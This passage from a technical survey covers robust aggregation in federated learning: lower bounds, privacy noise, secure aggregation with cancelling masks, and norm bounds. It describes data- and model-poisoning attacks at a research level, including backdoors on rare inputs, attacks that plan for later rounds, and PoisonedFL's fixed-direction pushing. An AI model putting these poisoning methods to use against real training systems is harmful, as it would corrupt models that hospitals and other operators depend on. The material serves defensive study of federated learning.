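If the noise is independent between rounds, its variance in the running average eventually falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value, which is 1/19 for β = 0.9 and 1/199 for β = 0.99. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, so a smaller spread limits how far they can deviate.

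Momentum reduces noise but does not make the clients' data more alike. A children's hospital that averages its gradients over 100 rounds still sends a gradient that reflects children's data. Consistent with this, Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against subtle attacks on uneven data, and that adding bucketing helped.

The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues separates the two effects. With momentum and a suitable step size, the expected squared length of the final gradient is at most of the order of

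κG² + σ√(κ + 1/(n − f))/√T,

where σ measures the sampling noise, T is the number of rounds and G² again limits how far honest clients' gradients differ. More rounds remove the second term but not the first.

Momentum works only if a client has a history, so it suits hospitals that take part in every round but not phones that the server selects once. For a consortium with uneven data, mixing combined with momentum is therefore the strongest option. For a large phone network, the trimmed mean with a small f is more practical, and groups of two are worth testing if f is well below a quarter of n.

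### The error that no rule can remove

If the server takes the median after bucketing or mixing, the two children's hospitals still don't affect the result. Bucketing averages the hospitals in pairs, and at most two of the five averages include a −3, so the median is still 1. Mixing changes the two hospitals' vectors from −3 to 0, but the other eight stay at 1, so the median is again 1.

The correct result is 0.2 if all ten hospitals are honest, and 1 if the two that sent −3 are malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to return the same answer. An answer of 0.6 is off by 0.4 in either case, and any other answer has a larger error in one of them.

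The same argument works for any share f/n. If that share of the clients sends a value at distance a from everyone else's, the two possible means lie (f/n)a apart, so any value the server outputs can be wrong by at least half that. When all the clients are honest, their average squared distance from the mean is (f/n)(1 − f/n)a². The squared error can therefore be at least a quarter of f/n times this average.

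Karimireddy and colleagues prove a corresponding limit for training. For any algorithm, there are honest clients and attackers for which the expected squared length of the final gradient is at least on the order of (f/n)G². More computation or more rounds cannot reduce this limit. Wang and colleagues give a constant of ¼, so when f/n = 20%, the gradient's root-mean-square length is at least 0.22G. Mixing reaches the same order, but with a much larger constant.

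This limit need not apply if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, because all their gradients then shrink to zero at the same point. Honest updates agree more and more as training goes on, and malicious ones stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the model can then converge fully, provided the differences between gradients are small enough relative to the gradient itself. They consider the condition realistic for modern networks. It is less plausible when the right answer to the same input differs between clients, as when two keyboard users usually follow the same phrase with different words.

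### Noise that clients add for privacy

A client that does not trust the server with its update can add random noise before sending it. The usual goal is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change what an observer sees. Guerraoui and colleagues use the standard definition: a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

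P[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

With ε = 0.2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, changing one record can make an outcome at most 22% more likely, plus one chance in 100,000. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

To make its update differentially private, the client limits each example's gradient to length C, averages the gradients over its batch and adds normally distributed noise to every coordinate. Guerraoui and colleagues trained a network with 79,510 parameters and C = 2. For ε = 0.2 per step, a batch of 50 and a dataset of 60,000 examples, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.044 per coordinate. The full noise vector then has a length of about 12, while the gradient's length is at most 2.

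Krum's guarantee requires a gradient much longer than the noise. With 15 clients and f = 3, the gradient must be more than about 7.8 times as long as the noise, and the example misses this condition by a factor of at least 48. Reducing the noise would only postpone the problem, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the privacy noise stays the same size.

The noise also helps attackers, because malicious clients don't have to add any. As in the earlier attack on Krum, an update without noise can be closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

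Larger batches help because each example has less effect on the average, so the client can add less noise. In the example above, a batch of 1,000 reduces the length of the noise from about 12 to 1.7. That still violates Krum's condition, but accuracy can recover even when the condition isn't met. Guerraoui and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which training stops improving once the gradient falls below a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of parameters, but larger batches can lower it.

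They tested this with 15 clients on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. In the more demanding settings, clients needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that private training reached with batches of about 50 and no attackers. In the hardest setting, with six malicious clients and ε = 0.05 per step, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500. The same model reached 84–85% without noise or attackers.

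Few phones hold 1,000 examples. These clients also sampled from one shared dataset, so the test left out the added difficulty of uneven data. Because ε applied to each step, the total privacy loss over 300 steps was larger than ε.

Momentum can reduce privacy noise too. This does not weaken the client's privacy, because averaging gradients that already contain the noise reveals nothing further about the data. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) builds on this with an algorithm that combines a robust rule, two layers of momentum and clipping. But *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) identifies an unavoidable error term when clients add their own noise and the server must also withstand malicious updates.

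A robust rule can still be worth using with private updates. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) simulated 20 banks and hospitals, a quarter of them malicious, learning to detect rare fraud and clinical risk. Combining the trimmed mean with privacy noise gave roughly four times the F1 score of averaging on the rare class, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. The trimmed mean did better still without noise, and its advantage over averaging shrank as the noise increased. The trimmed mean also broke down when the malicious share approached the share that the server trimmed, so the operator has to tune the noise and the trimming together.

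When a paper reports high accuracy with both protections, its ε should be checked. *Beyond Trade-offs* (2025) includes a Fashion-MNIST test with ε = 4.5, but to preserve accuracy, it adds so little noise in its CIFAR-10 tests that ε exceeds 300. At ε = 300, the definition allows one record to make an outcome about 10¹³⁰ times more likely, so it provides no meaningful protection.

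## Why the rules cannot run on a secure sum

In secure aggregation, clients add random numbers to their updates that cancel when the server adds everything up. The server gets the correct sum and learns nothing else about the individual updates. The random numbers don't make the model less accurate, unlike privacy noise that stays in it. Every robust rule described so far needs more than the sum, so none of them can run in its ordinary form with secure aggregation.

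### Masks that cancel out

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the protocol that many later ones build on. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. All arithmetic is modulo some number R, so totals wrap round to 0 when they reach R, as the minutes on a clock do at 60.

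In an example with R = 100, three clients, A, B and C, have the values 5, 7 and 2. A and B share the mask 31, A and C share 64, and B and C share 18. In each pair, the client that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask.

| Client | Value | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 31 + 64 = 100 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 31 + 18 = −6 | 94 |
| C | 2 | 2 − 64 − 18 = −80 | 20 |

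The messages add up to 114, which is 14 modulo 100, and 5 + 7 + 2 is also 14.

The server can't work out the three values from the messages. The values 10, 1 and 3 also add up to 14, and the masks 31, 59 and 24 would turn them into the same three messages. For any three values that add up to 14, 100 of the million possible combinations of masks produce 0, 94 and 20, so the messages give the server no reason to prefer one set of values to another. Bonawitz and colleagues state the general lemma that, with random masks, the messages are uniformly random except that their sum is correct.

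A real update has d coordinates, and each needs its own mask. Exchanging full-length masks between all pairs of clients would take far too much data, so the clients exchange short public keys instead. Each pair derives a shared secret seed from these keys, and a pseudorandom generator expands the seed into d numbers.

Clients must also turn their updates into whole numbers. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) suggests clipping, scaling and rounding them. The modulus R must be larger than the largest total that honest clients could produce. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit values, each coordinate takes 26 bits, and for a model with about a million parameters each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. *DisAgg* (2026) reports that rounding barely reduces accuracy if the modulus is at least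 2³², a standard choice.

The masks must be new in every round. If C reused its masks and its value rose from 2 to 6, its message would rise from 20 to 24, and the server would learn the change. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) reports this flaw in MicroSecAgg, which sets up its masks only once to save communication. The attack it describes subtracts one masked update from another. The server probably could not do this, because MicroSecAgg clients send each masked update only as an exponent, on a base that changes every round.

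### When a client drops out

Suppose C loses its connection after the clients have agreed on their masks. The messages from A and B add up to 94 instead of 12, because nothing cancels the masks 64 and 18 that they share with C.

To fix this, every client splits its secret key into pieces at the start and gives one piece to each of the others. Any t pieces can reconstruct the key, but t − 1 pieces reveal nothing. When C drops out, the remaining clients send the server their pieces of C's key. The server recomputes the two masks and subtracts them, which gives 94 − 82 = 12.

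However, C may only have been slow. If its message of 20 arrives after the server has learned the masks, the server can compute 20 + 64 + 18 = 102, which modulo 100 is C's private value of 2. Each client therefore also adds a private mask and distributes pieces of it too. The server may collect pieces of the private mask if the client's message arrived in time, or pieces of the key if the client dropped out. Honest clients never release both for the same client. If C's private mask is 40, its late message is 60, and removing the two shared masks leaves 42. The server cannot work out the 2 from this.

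A dishonest server could tell some clients that client C had dropped out and tell others that it hadn't. In the version of the protocol that guards against this, clients sign the list of those whose messages arrived and release their pieces only if at least t clients have signed the same list. The server needs 2t signatures to get two conflicting lists approved. If c of the n clients collude with the server and sign both lists, and the others sign only one, the server can collect at most n + c signatures. The updates therefore stay private if 2t > n + c. When just under a third of the clients may collude, t has to be a little over two thirds of n.

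Handling dropouts also takes a lot of computation, because the server must regenerate the mask shared by each missing client and each remaining one. In tests with 500 clients and 100,000 parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of server time without dropouts and 62 seconds when 10% of clients dropped out.

A malicious client can also interfere with the protocol. Using the wrong mask has the same effect as submitting a different value, but malformed messages can stop the server from getting any sum. *Armadillo* (2025) presents a system designed to deliver the sum despite such messages. The paper calls this property robustness, but a correct sum can still include a harmful update.

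### What each rule needs

The rules in the earlier sections all need information about individual updates. The norm bound in the last row of the table, which limits the length of each update, needs the least.

| Defence | What the server must know |
|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum, nearest-neighbour mixing | the distance between every pair of updates |
| Geometric median, centred clipping | the distance of each update from a central point |
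| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | the order of the clients' values in each coordinate |
| Bulyan | the pairwise distances and the order of the values |
| RandEigen, DnC | each update's position along the direction of greatest variance |
| FLTrust | the angle between each update and the server's own |
| Norm bound | the length of each update |

*PoCQ* (2026), which proposes a defence for networks without a server, also points out that Krum, the trimmed mean and the median require one party to have access to all the updates of a round. Methods that follow clients over time need individual updates too. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the example of FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates don't fit their own history.

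The rules cannot use the masked messages in place of the updates. In the example with three clients, the median value is 5, which belongs to A, but the median message is 20, which comes from C, the client with the lowest value. Different masks would have put the messages in a different order. So, Güler and Avestimehr (2020) note in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* that a masked update could correspond to any point in the parameter space.

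Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates. Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients each send 10. The sum is 25. Seven honest clients sending 3.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.6, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.7 would produce the same sum. The honest mean is 1.0 in the first case and 3.57 in the second, but the server has to give the same answer in both. In at least one case, its error must therefore be at least half the difference between the two means, or about 1.29.

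### No function of the sum is robust

The same reasoning covers every rule that uses only the sum. Let S be the sum of the n updates and let the server apply g(S), where g is any function. As with plain averaging, one malicious client can set S to any value, so it can choose any output that g can produce. The server can prevent this only by making g constant, and then the honest clients have no influence either.

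The robustness coefficient κ* gives a stricter version of the argument. A finite κ* limits a rule's error to a multiple of the spread of the honest updates, so the rule must make no error when those updates are identical.

1. Suppose all n clients send the same vector v. The sum is nv and the rule must return v, so g(nv) = v.
2. This holds for every v, so g(S) = S/n. Plain averaging is the only candidate.
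3. Now suppose n − 1 honest clients send v and one malicious client sends nw − (n − 1)v. The sum is nw, so the rule returns w, which can be as far from v as the attacker wants.

Therefore, no rule that uses only the sum has a finite coefficient, even when f = 1 and n is in the millions. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help, because the probabilities of its outputs would still depend only on S. Records of earlier rounds don't help much either. The server may use them to reject some sums, but the attacker can still choose any sum the server would accept.

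The proof assumes that the attacker knows the sum of the honest updates, but secure aggregation hides that sum from clients until the round ends. Without it, the attacker loses only some precision, as it does against plain averaging.

### Clipping the sum

The server could try to fix this by limiting the length of the sum. If the sum is too long, the server scales it down to the maximum length without changing its direction.

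Suppose 99 honest clients each send (1, 0), and the server limits the sum to a length of 100. One malicious client sends (0, 10,000). The sum is (99, 10,000), which the server scales down to about (0.99, 100). The model takes a step of normal length almost entirely in the attacker's direction, and the honest clients' contribution shrinks by 99%. If the server could limit each update to a length of 1 before adding them, the sum would be (99, 1).

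Clipping the sum still gives some protection because it limits how far the model can move in one round. A client that takes part only once may therefore be unable to replace the whole model. But in a consortium, a compromised member can steer the model a little further in every round.

### Totals that wrap round

Modular arithmetic caps each coordinate of the total at R − 1, but in practice this limit is too loose to constrain an attacker.

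If honest values in the earlier example with three clients and R = 100 lie between 0 and 33, three of them never add up to more than 99. If C submits 90 instead of 2, the total is 5 + 7 + 90 = 102, which wraps round to 2. Submitting 90 therefore has the same effect as submitting −10. The server receives a total of 2, which honest values could also produce, so it cannot detect the wraparound.

The server also cannot check C's message for values above 33. C's message would be 8 instead of 20, but random masks make every message from 0 to 99 equally likely, whatever the underlying value.

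Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a client can gain disproportionate influence by submitting a value outside the expected range. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit values, an honest client can add at most 65,535 to a coordinate of the total. A malicious client can add up to 67,107,840, the most that 1,024 honest clients could add together. They also note that a client could be less conspicuous, for example by doubling its real values.

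### What the server can still check

The server still knows the sum and the new model that it produces, and it can inspect both before it accepts the round.

The server can compare the average update with those of earlier rounds, which catches crude attacks but misses subtler ones. If the honest values in some coordinate have standard deviation σ, the average of 100 of them varies by about 0.1σ. A malicious client can submit a value 10σ away from the honest mean and shift the average by only 0.1σ, which is within its usual variation. A server that could see the individual values would notice the 10σ deviation immediately.

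The server can also test the new model on held-out data and reject the round if the model has become worse. It needs suitable data and has to tolerate some bad rounds, since honest rounds late in training often improve the model very little or make it slightly worse. It can also track whether accuracy keeps rising over many rounds, which is why Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues argue in *RoFL* (2021) that operators will eventually notice attacks on overall accuracy. Detection is likely when training stalls, but less likely when an attack lowers accuracy by only a few points, and a backdoor may not change the test result at all.

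Clients have more varied data than the server, so they can help with testing. In *BaFFLe* (2020), a changing group of clients test each new model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. The votes concern only the shared model, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation. Each client has one vote, however extreme its update was, which gives a malicious minority much less power than it has over a sum. But honest voters can object only to errors that show up on their own data, and an attacker can choose a trigger that appears in none of it.

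Rejecting rounds also slows training. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest running the protocol again with different clients if the sum is obviously malformed. When 1% of a large population is malicious and each round samples 100 clients at random, 37% of rounds contain no malicious client. If malicious clients spoil every round they join, the server must run about 2.7 rounds for each one it keeps. At 5%, only about one round in 170 has no malicious client. The model is safe from those attacks, but the attacker has practically stopped training. In a consortium where every member takes part in every round, a single compromised member is enough to stop training.

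### Why a bad sum doesn't identify the client

Even if the server is certain that a sum is bad, any of the n clients could be responsible, because for each one there is a value that would produce this sum while all the others behaved honestly. *BaFFLe* describes this as a loss of accountability, because the server cannot hold clients responsible for updates it cannot see.

Over many rounds, the server can gather some evidence, since it knows who took part in each. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, gave clients image data with different shares of random labels, from none to all of them, and tried to rank the clients by data quality from the sums alone. Their scoring has three rules:

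- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gains a point.
- If a round improves the model less than the following round does, everyone in it loses a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

After 100 rounds, the ranking was better than chance in all 12 settings Pejó and colleagues tried, though it became less accurate as the number of clients grew. The largest setting had 100 clients, of whom 10 took part in each round, so each client appeared about ten times. In a network of phones, a device may appear only once, in which case it gets the same score as everyone else in that round. In a consortium where all members always take part, their scores are identical. The method therefore suits only systems between these extremes. The clients in the experiments also had otherwise similar data. In practice, an honest children's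 hospital might get a low score because its patients are different. Pejó and colleagues treat the ranking as a privacy leak that needs fixing.

Rerunning the round without a suspect would test more directly whether that client caused the problem, but it would also reveal the suspect's update, which is the difference between the two sums. In the three-client example, the full sum is 14 and the sum without C is 12, so C's value is 2. If C is innocent, the server has exposed an honest client's update. Requiring a minimum number of clients in every sum doesn't prevent this, because a sum of 100 updates and a sum of 99 of them still differ by one update.

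The subtraction is exact only if the other clients send the same updates both times. If they train on new random batches of data, the differences between their updates add noise to the result. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) shows that ordinary training can leak updates in the same way once the model has almost stopped changing. Suppose the server has the sums for A and B (12), B and C (9), and A and C (7). It can compute A's value as (12 + 7 − 9)/2 = 5. If the clients' models stayed fixed and the server picked a fixed fraction of clients at random each round, it could very probably recover every client's model after about as many rounds as there are clients. The paper proposes selecting clients in fixed batches, so that the server can never isolate one client from the rest of its batch, even if that client is malicious.

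Searching by halves has the same problem. The server could split 100 clients into two groups of 50, find the group with the bad sum, and keep splitting until it reached one client, in at most seven splits, but it would then see that client's individual update. A malicious client could also behave honestly during the search and resume its attack afterwards.

### The exact limit

The impossibility argument assumes that the server's output depends on the updates only through their sum, and that a client can submit any update. It applies however the server obtains the sum. This includes homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, if only the sum is decrypted.

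In *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026) write that it remains unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum are compatible with existing secure aggregation. They are clearly incompatible with a protocol that reveals a single sum over all the clients. The paper's protocol only averages, and it assumes that clients follow it honestly, which may be reasonable for hospitals bound by contracts. The paper also argues that the server may not need to see even the sum, as long as the clients can decrypt it. The clients would then have to test the model themselves.

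Privacy and robustness may still be compatible, because an operator can change either premise. Clients can prove that a hidden update is within bounds, which limits what a malicious client can submit. The server can apply a robust rule to the sums of small groups, as Zhu and colleagues propose for their own rules. Güler and Avestimehr run a rule similar to Multi-Krum on updates that stay hidden. Their server learns the sum of the selected updates and the distances between updates, but not the updates themselves. Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead of general-purpose secure computation of robust rules prohibitive, but this doesn't prove that it can't be done.

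## How much a limit on update length prevents

A server that cannot compare updates can still apply a norm bound, which limits every update to a maximum length B. Checking one update against the bound doesn't require the others, so this is the easiest of the earlier checks to keep under secure aggregation. A malicious client won't follow the bound by choice, but the server can use cryptographic proofs to enforce it on a hidden update.

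Clipping is the usual way to apply the bound. It replaces an update u with

u × min(1, B/‖u‖),

so an update that is too long shrinks to length B and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is. The server then averages the results. This takes about as much work as plain averaging, and in the test on CIFAR-10 without attackers, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the same accuracy for both, 86.6%.

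### What malicious clients can do within the bound

The average of n clipped updates is the sum of the honest ones divided by n, plus the sum of the f malicious ones divided by n. Each malicious update has length B at most, so together they can move the average by at most

fB/n.

If the server limits each update to length B, f malicious clients out of n can add a vector of length at most fB/n to the average. With 100 clients and f = 7, this is 0.07B. The average can be up to twice that far from the honest mean, because the malicious clients also take the place of honest ones. For example, if all the honest clients send v, with length B, and the malicious ones send −v, the average differs from v by 2fB/n.

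In that example the honest updates are identical, but the norm-bounded average still has a nonzero error, whereas Krum would return exactly v. The norm-bounded average therefore has no finite robustness coefficient, even though its error is limited.

A shift of 0.07B is small compared with one update of length B, but it may not be small compared with the average update. Late in training, honest updates may be mostly noise. If 93 honest updates of length B point in unrelated directions, they contribute only about 0.1B to the average, while seven colluders who all push in the same direction contribute 0.07B.

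The bound can also apply to the largest coordinate (L-infinity) instead of the length (L2). If no coordinate may exceed b, the malicious clients can shift all d coordinates of the average by fb/n each, for a total shift of fb√d/n. For the earlier image classifier, √d is about 1,290, so the L-infinity bound is much looser unless b is tiny.

Clipping reduces the influence of unusual honest clients but, unlike a filter, does not remove it. In the earlier example, eight hospitals send 1 and two children's hospitals send −3, so the mean is 0.2 and the median is 1. With B = 1.5, each −3 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.5. This differs from the average of the honest updates by 0.3 if all ten hospitals are honest, and by 0.5 if the two children's hospitals are malicious.

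### Fixed bounds and bounds based on the median

The bound should be close to the length of an honest update, which depends on the model, the clients' data and the training settings. Lycklama and colleagues tried several fixed bounds on digit recognition, with 30 of 3,383 clients taking part in each round, and on CIFAR-10, with 40 of 100 clients taking part in each round.

| Task | Too tight (slows training) | Works | Too loose (lets backdoors in) |
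|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 30 |

A fixed bound becomes looser over time because honest updates usually shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues therefore recommend setting each round's bound to r times the median length of the clients' updates. With r = 1, clipping would shorten about half of the updates and slow training. With r = 1.5, training was as fast as without a bound. The bound then ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for digits, compared with the fixed bound of 1.0, and from 1.96 to 2.81 for CIFAR-10.

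To compute the median, the server needs to know the length of each update. Clients can report the lengths, which Lycklama and colleagues consider an acceptable loss of privacy, and some protocols approximate the median without revealing individual lengths. The server doesn't have to verify the reports, because the median stays within the range of the honest lengths as long as fewer than half of the clients lie. It must still check that each update respects the resulting bound.

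### The case that a bound is enough

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that simple defences are sufficient for large phone networks. They looked only at attacks on overall accuracy and tested three datasets:

- FEMNIST, with 34,000 clients, 50 per round and 500 rounds
- CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients, 25 per round and 1,000 rounds
- Purchase, which classifies shoppers by their buying habits, with 5,000 clients, 25 per round and 500 rounds

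In the paper's attacks with false updates, the attacker trains the model to increase its errors, then scales the resulting update to the largest size that gets past the defence. The attacker knows the length limit, so the update has exactly that length. The table gives the accuracy under plain averaging with the shares of malicious clients that the paper treats as realistic.

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
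|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because elsewhere the paper reports a loss of about 2 points, not 10, from false updates and about 5 points from false data.

These results make plain averaging look safer than it is. With 50 clients in each of 500 rounds and 0.01% of them malicious, the server receives an average of 2.5 malicious updates during training, and one is enough to ruin the model. The chance that none arrives is only about 8%. But Shejwalkar and colleagues score each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so the figures may largely reflect how far training got before the first malicious update arrived. An operator who relies on plain averaging needs to at least keep earlier versions of the model and be ready to restore one.

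Sampling also gives less protection in larger rounds. If 5,000 phones take part and 0.01% of the population is malicious, 39% of rounds include at least one malicious client. Under a norm bound, round size matters much less, because a larger round includes more malicious clients but gives each one less weight.

With a norm bound, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most 1 point at realistic shares of malicious clients. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the loss was less than 1 point in most settings. With 10% malicious, the norm bound did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and about as well on CIFAR-10, although it takes less computation and lacks a comparable proof.

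The norm bound did less well in a longer test. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, it lost up to 5 points of accuracy, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none. The small shifts the bound permits can evidently add up over many rounds.

The case depends on how many devices an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, and the attacker must also break into its software, avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. They argue that someone with that access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. They also assume that the operator keeps out fake devices, and say that an operator who can't do this isn't ready for federated learning.

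These arguments are reasonable for a keyboard with a billion installations, where 0.01% is 100,000 phones and the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. In a network of a million phones, 0.01% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500. An attacker could afford a much larger share of that network, so an operator should estimate how many devices an attacker could obtain and then calculate the percentage.

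### Backdoors on common and rare inputs

Lycklama and colleagues tested norm bounds against backdoors. Without a bound, one malicious client selected for a single round could insert a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 on the digit task or by 100 on CIFAR-10. Fixed bounds of 4.0 and 5.0 stopped the attack, even when the attacker adapted its training to the bound.

An attacker who takes part in every round has more chances to corrupt the model. In experiments with such an attacker, the result depended on whether honest clients had examples of the inputs that the attacker wanted misclassified. The common inputs were ordinary sevens, which the attacker wanted the model to classify as ones, and green cars, which it wanted classified as birds. The rare inputs were sevens written in the European style and Southwest Airlines aeroplanes, which do not appear in the original dataset.

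When one client in every round was malicious and updates were limited to 1.5 times the median length, backdoors on common inputs worked less than 10% of the time throughout training. Backdoors on rare inputs reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds for digits and 500 rounds for CIFAR-10.

Honest clients with ordinary sevens in their data keep correcting the model's errors on them. If almost nobody has European sevens, few honest updates counteract the backdoor, and the attacker's small contributions accumulate. Tightening the limit enough to prevent this would also stop the model from learning from honest clients with unusual data. The attacker doesn't need to falsify its updates, since training on false data also worked, though less well on the rare images.

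An attacker who can alter the input when the model is in use, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, can also make a common input rare. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pattern of pixels to the ordinary images, backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85% for digits and 25% for CIFAR-10.

With more malicious clients, backdoors on common inputs worked too. For digits, they almost never worked when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was low when up to 5% of the clients were malicious and passed 50% when half of them were.

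Lycklama and colleagues still recommend norm bounds because an attacker can easily be selected once but would find it hard to be selected in nearly every round. They estimate that this would require controlling more than 1% of all clients, or hundreds of thousands of phones in a large network. This reasoning does not apply to a consortium, where one compromised hospital out of ten has about three times the share of the single attacker in these tests.

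In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where all clients take part in every round, clipping also helped more against attacks on accuracy than against targeted attacks. On MNIST, it raised the average accuracy under attacks on accuracy from 62.4% to 77.9%, but reduced the success rate of targeted attacks only from 76.7% to 75.6%.

### An attack that plans for later rounds

A phone that takes part only occasionally needs a backdoor that lasts between its appearances. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, designed an attack for this purpose. Before it sends an update, the malicious client does the following:

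1. It uses its own data to imitate the updates of a few honest clients.
2. It averages them with its draft update and simulates several further rounds of honest training.
3. It measures how well the backdoor and the ordinary task work after each simulated round.
4. It adjusts the draft to improve those results, and repeats the process.

The attacker thus chooses changes that later honest updates are unlikely to erase. On CIFAR-10 it simulated nine rounds.

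Wen and colleagues tested norm-bounded averaging against a backdoor attacker who plans ahead, using 100 clients with ten per round. One malicious client appeared in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, and training then continued without it until round 2,000. A small patch on the image triggered the backdoor. In the run they plot, the backdoor still worked about 60% of the time at the end, compared with 20% for an attacker who didn't plan ahead.

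The difference was usually smaller than in that run. Over five runs with uneven data, backdoor accuracy after the last attack averaged 73.8% with planning and 47.6% without. In a test on classifying tweets as positive or negative, the averages were 29.9% and 26.9%.

Lycklama and colleagues also used this attack, and with a suitable limit on update length it still failed on common inputs. The two results are compatible because inputs with a patch that appears in no honest client's data are rare.

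The attack became weaker in larger rounds, which is consistent with the limit of fB/n. With more than 20 clients per round, 100 appearances were no longer enough for the attack to succeed. Krum, Multi-Krum and the median also resisted the attack well, but they noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Pushing in the same direction for many rounds

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) explain that earlier attacks on accuracy often fail against defences because they choose a new harmful direction in each round, so a later round can undo part of an earlier one. In one test, more than 35% of the coordinates changed sign from one malicious update to the next.

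The PoisonedFL attack keeps its shifts from partly cancelling each other across rounds by choosing a direction once. For each model parameter, the attacker decides at random whether to increase or decrease it, and all the malicious clients push that way for the rest of training. Over T rounds, shifts of size a in unrelated directions move the model only about a√T, while shifts in the same direction move it aT. For 1,000 rounds, the distances are about 32a and 1,000a.

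An attacker can pick the direction at random, because a model that moves far enough in a random direction loses its accuracy. A short step in that direction probably changes the loss very little, so honest updates would hardly counteract it at first.

The attacker sees only the successive versions of the shared model. It uses the model's latest change to estimate how large honest updates are in each coordinate, and gives its own updates similar proportions. It also checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the previous 50 rounds. If the signs of the model's movement match those of the chosen direction no better than chance, a defence is probably filtering out the attacker's updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

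Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. The table gives the share of test inputs the model got wrong under a norm bound.

| Dataset | No attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 90.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15.6% | 86.3% |
| Purchase | 8.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 90.0% |
| FEMNIST | 26.2% | 95.5% |

Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean did no better than the length limit on CIFAR-10, so giving up secure aggregation to use one of them would not have stopped this attack. The operator would notice such a collapse and could restore an earlier model, but the attacker could prevent any further training.

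### Why the two sides disagree

The studies assume very different numbers of malicious updates. Let q be the average share of a round's updates that are malicious. Under a norm bound B, malicious clients can push the model by at most qB per round on average, and by TqB over T rounds if they always push in the same direction. The table applies this to 1,000 rounds.

| Study | Malicious share | Largest push in 1,000 rounds | Result under a norm bound |
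|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, false updates | 0.01% | 0.1B | accuracy fell by at most 1 point |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, higher share | 1% | 10B | accuracy fell by less than 1 point in most settings |
| Wen and colleagues | 2% during the attack | 20B | backdoor with a patch worked 74% of the time on CIFAR-10 |
| Lycklama and colleagues | 2.5–3.3% | 25–33B | backdoors worked on rare inputs but not common ones |
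| Xie and colleagues | 17% | 167B | CIFAR-10 model no better than guessing |

The first and last results do not contradict each other, because an attacker with 17% of the clients can push the model about 1,700 times as far as one with 0.01%. The disagreement is about which attacker is realistic. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can imitate phones with software on a laptop, which Shejwalkar and colleagues expect the operator to prevent. A norm bound alone limits each client's influence but not the number of clients, so an attacker who registers ten times as many clients gets ten times the influence.

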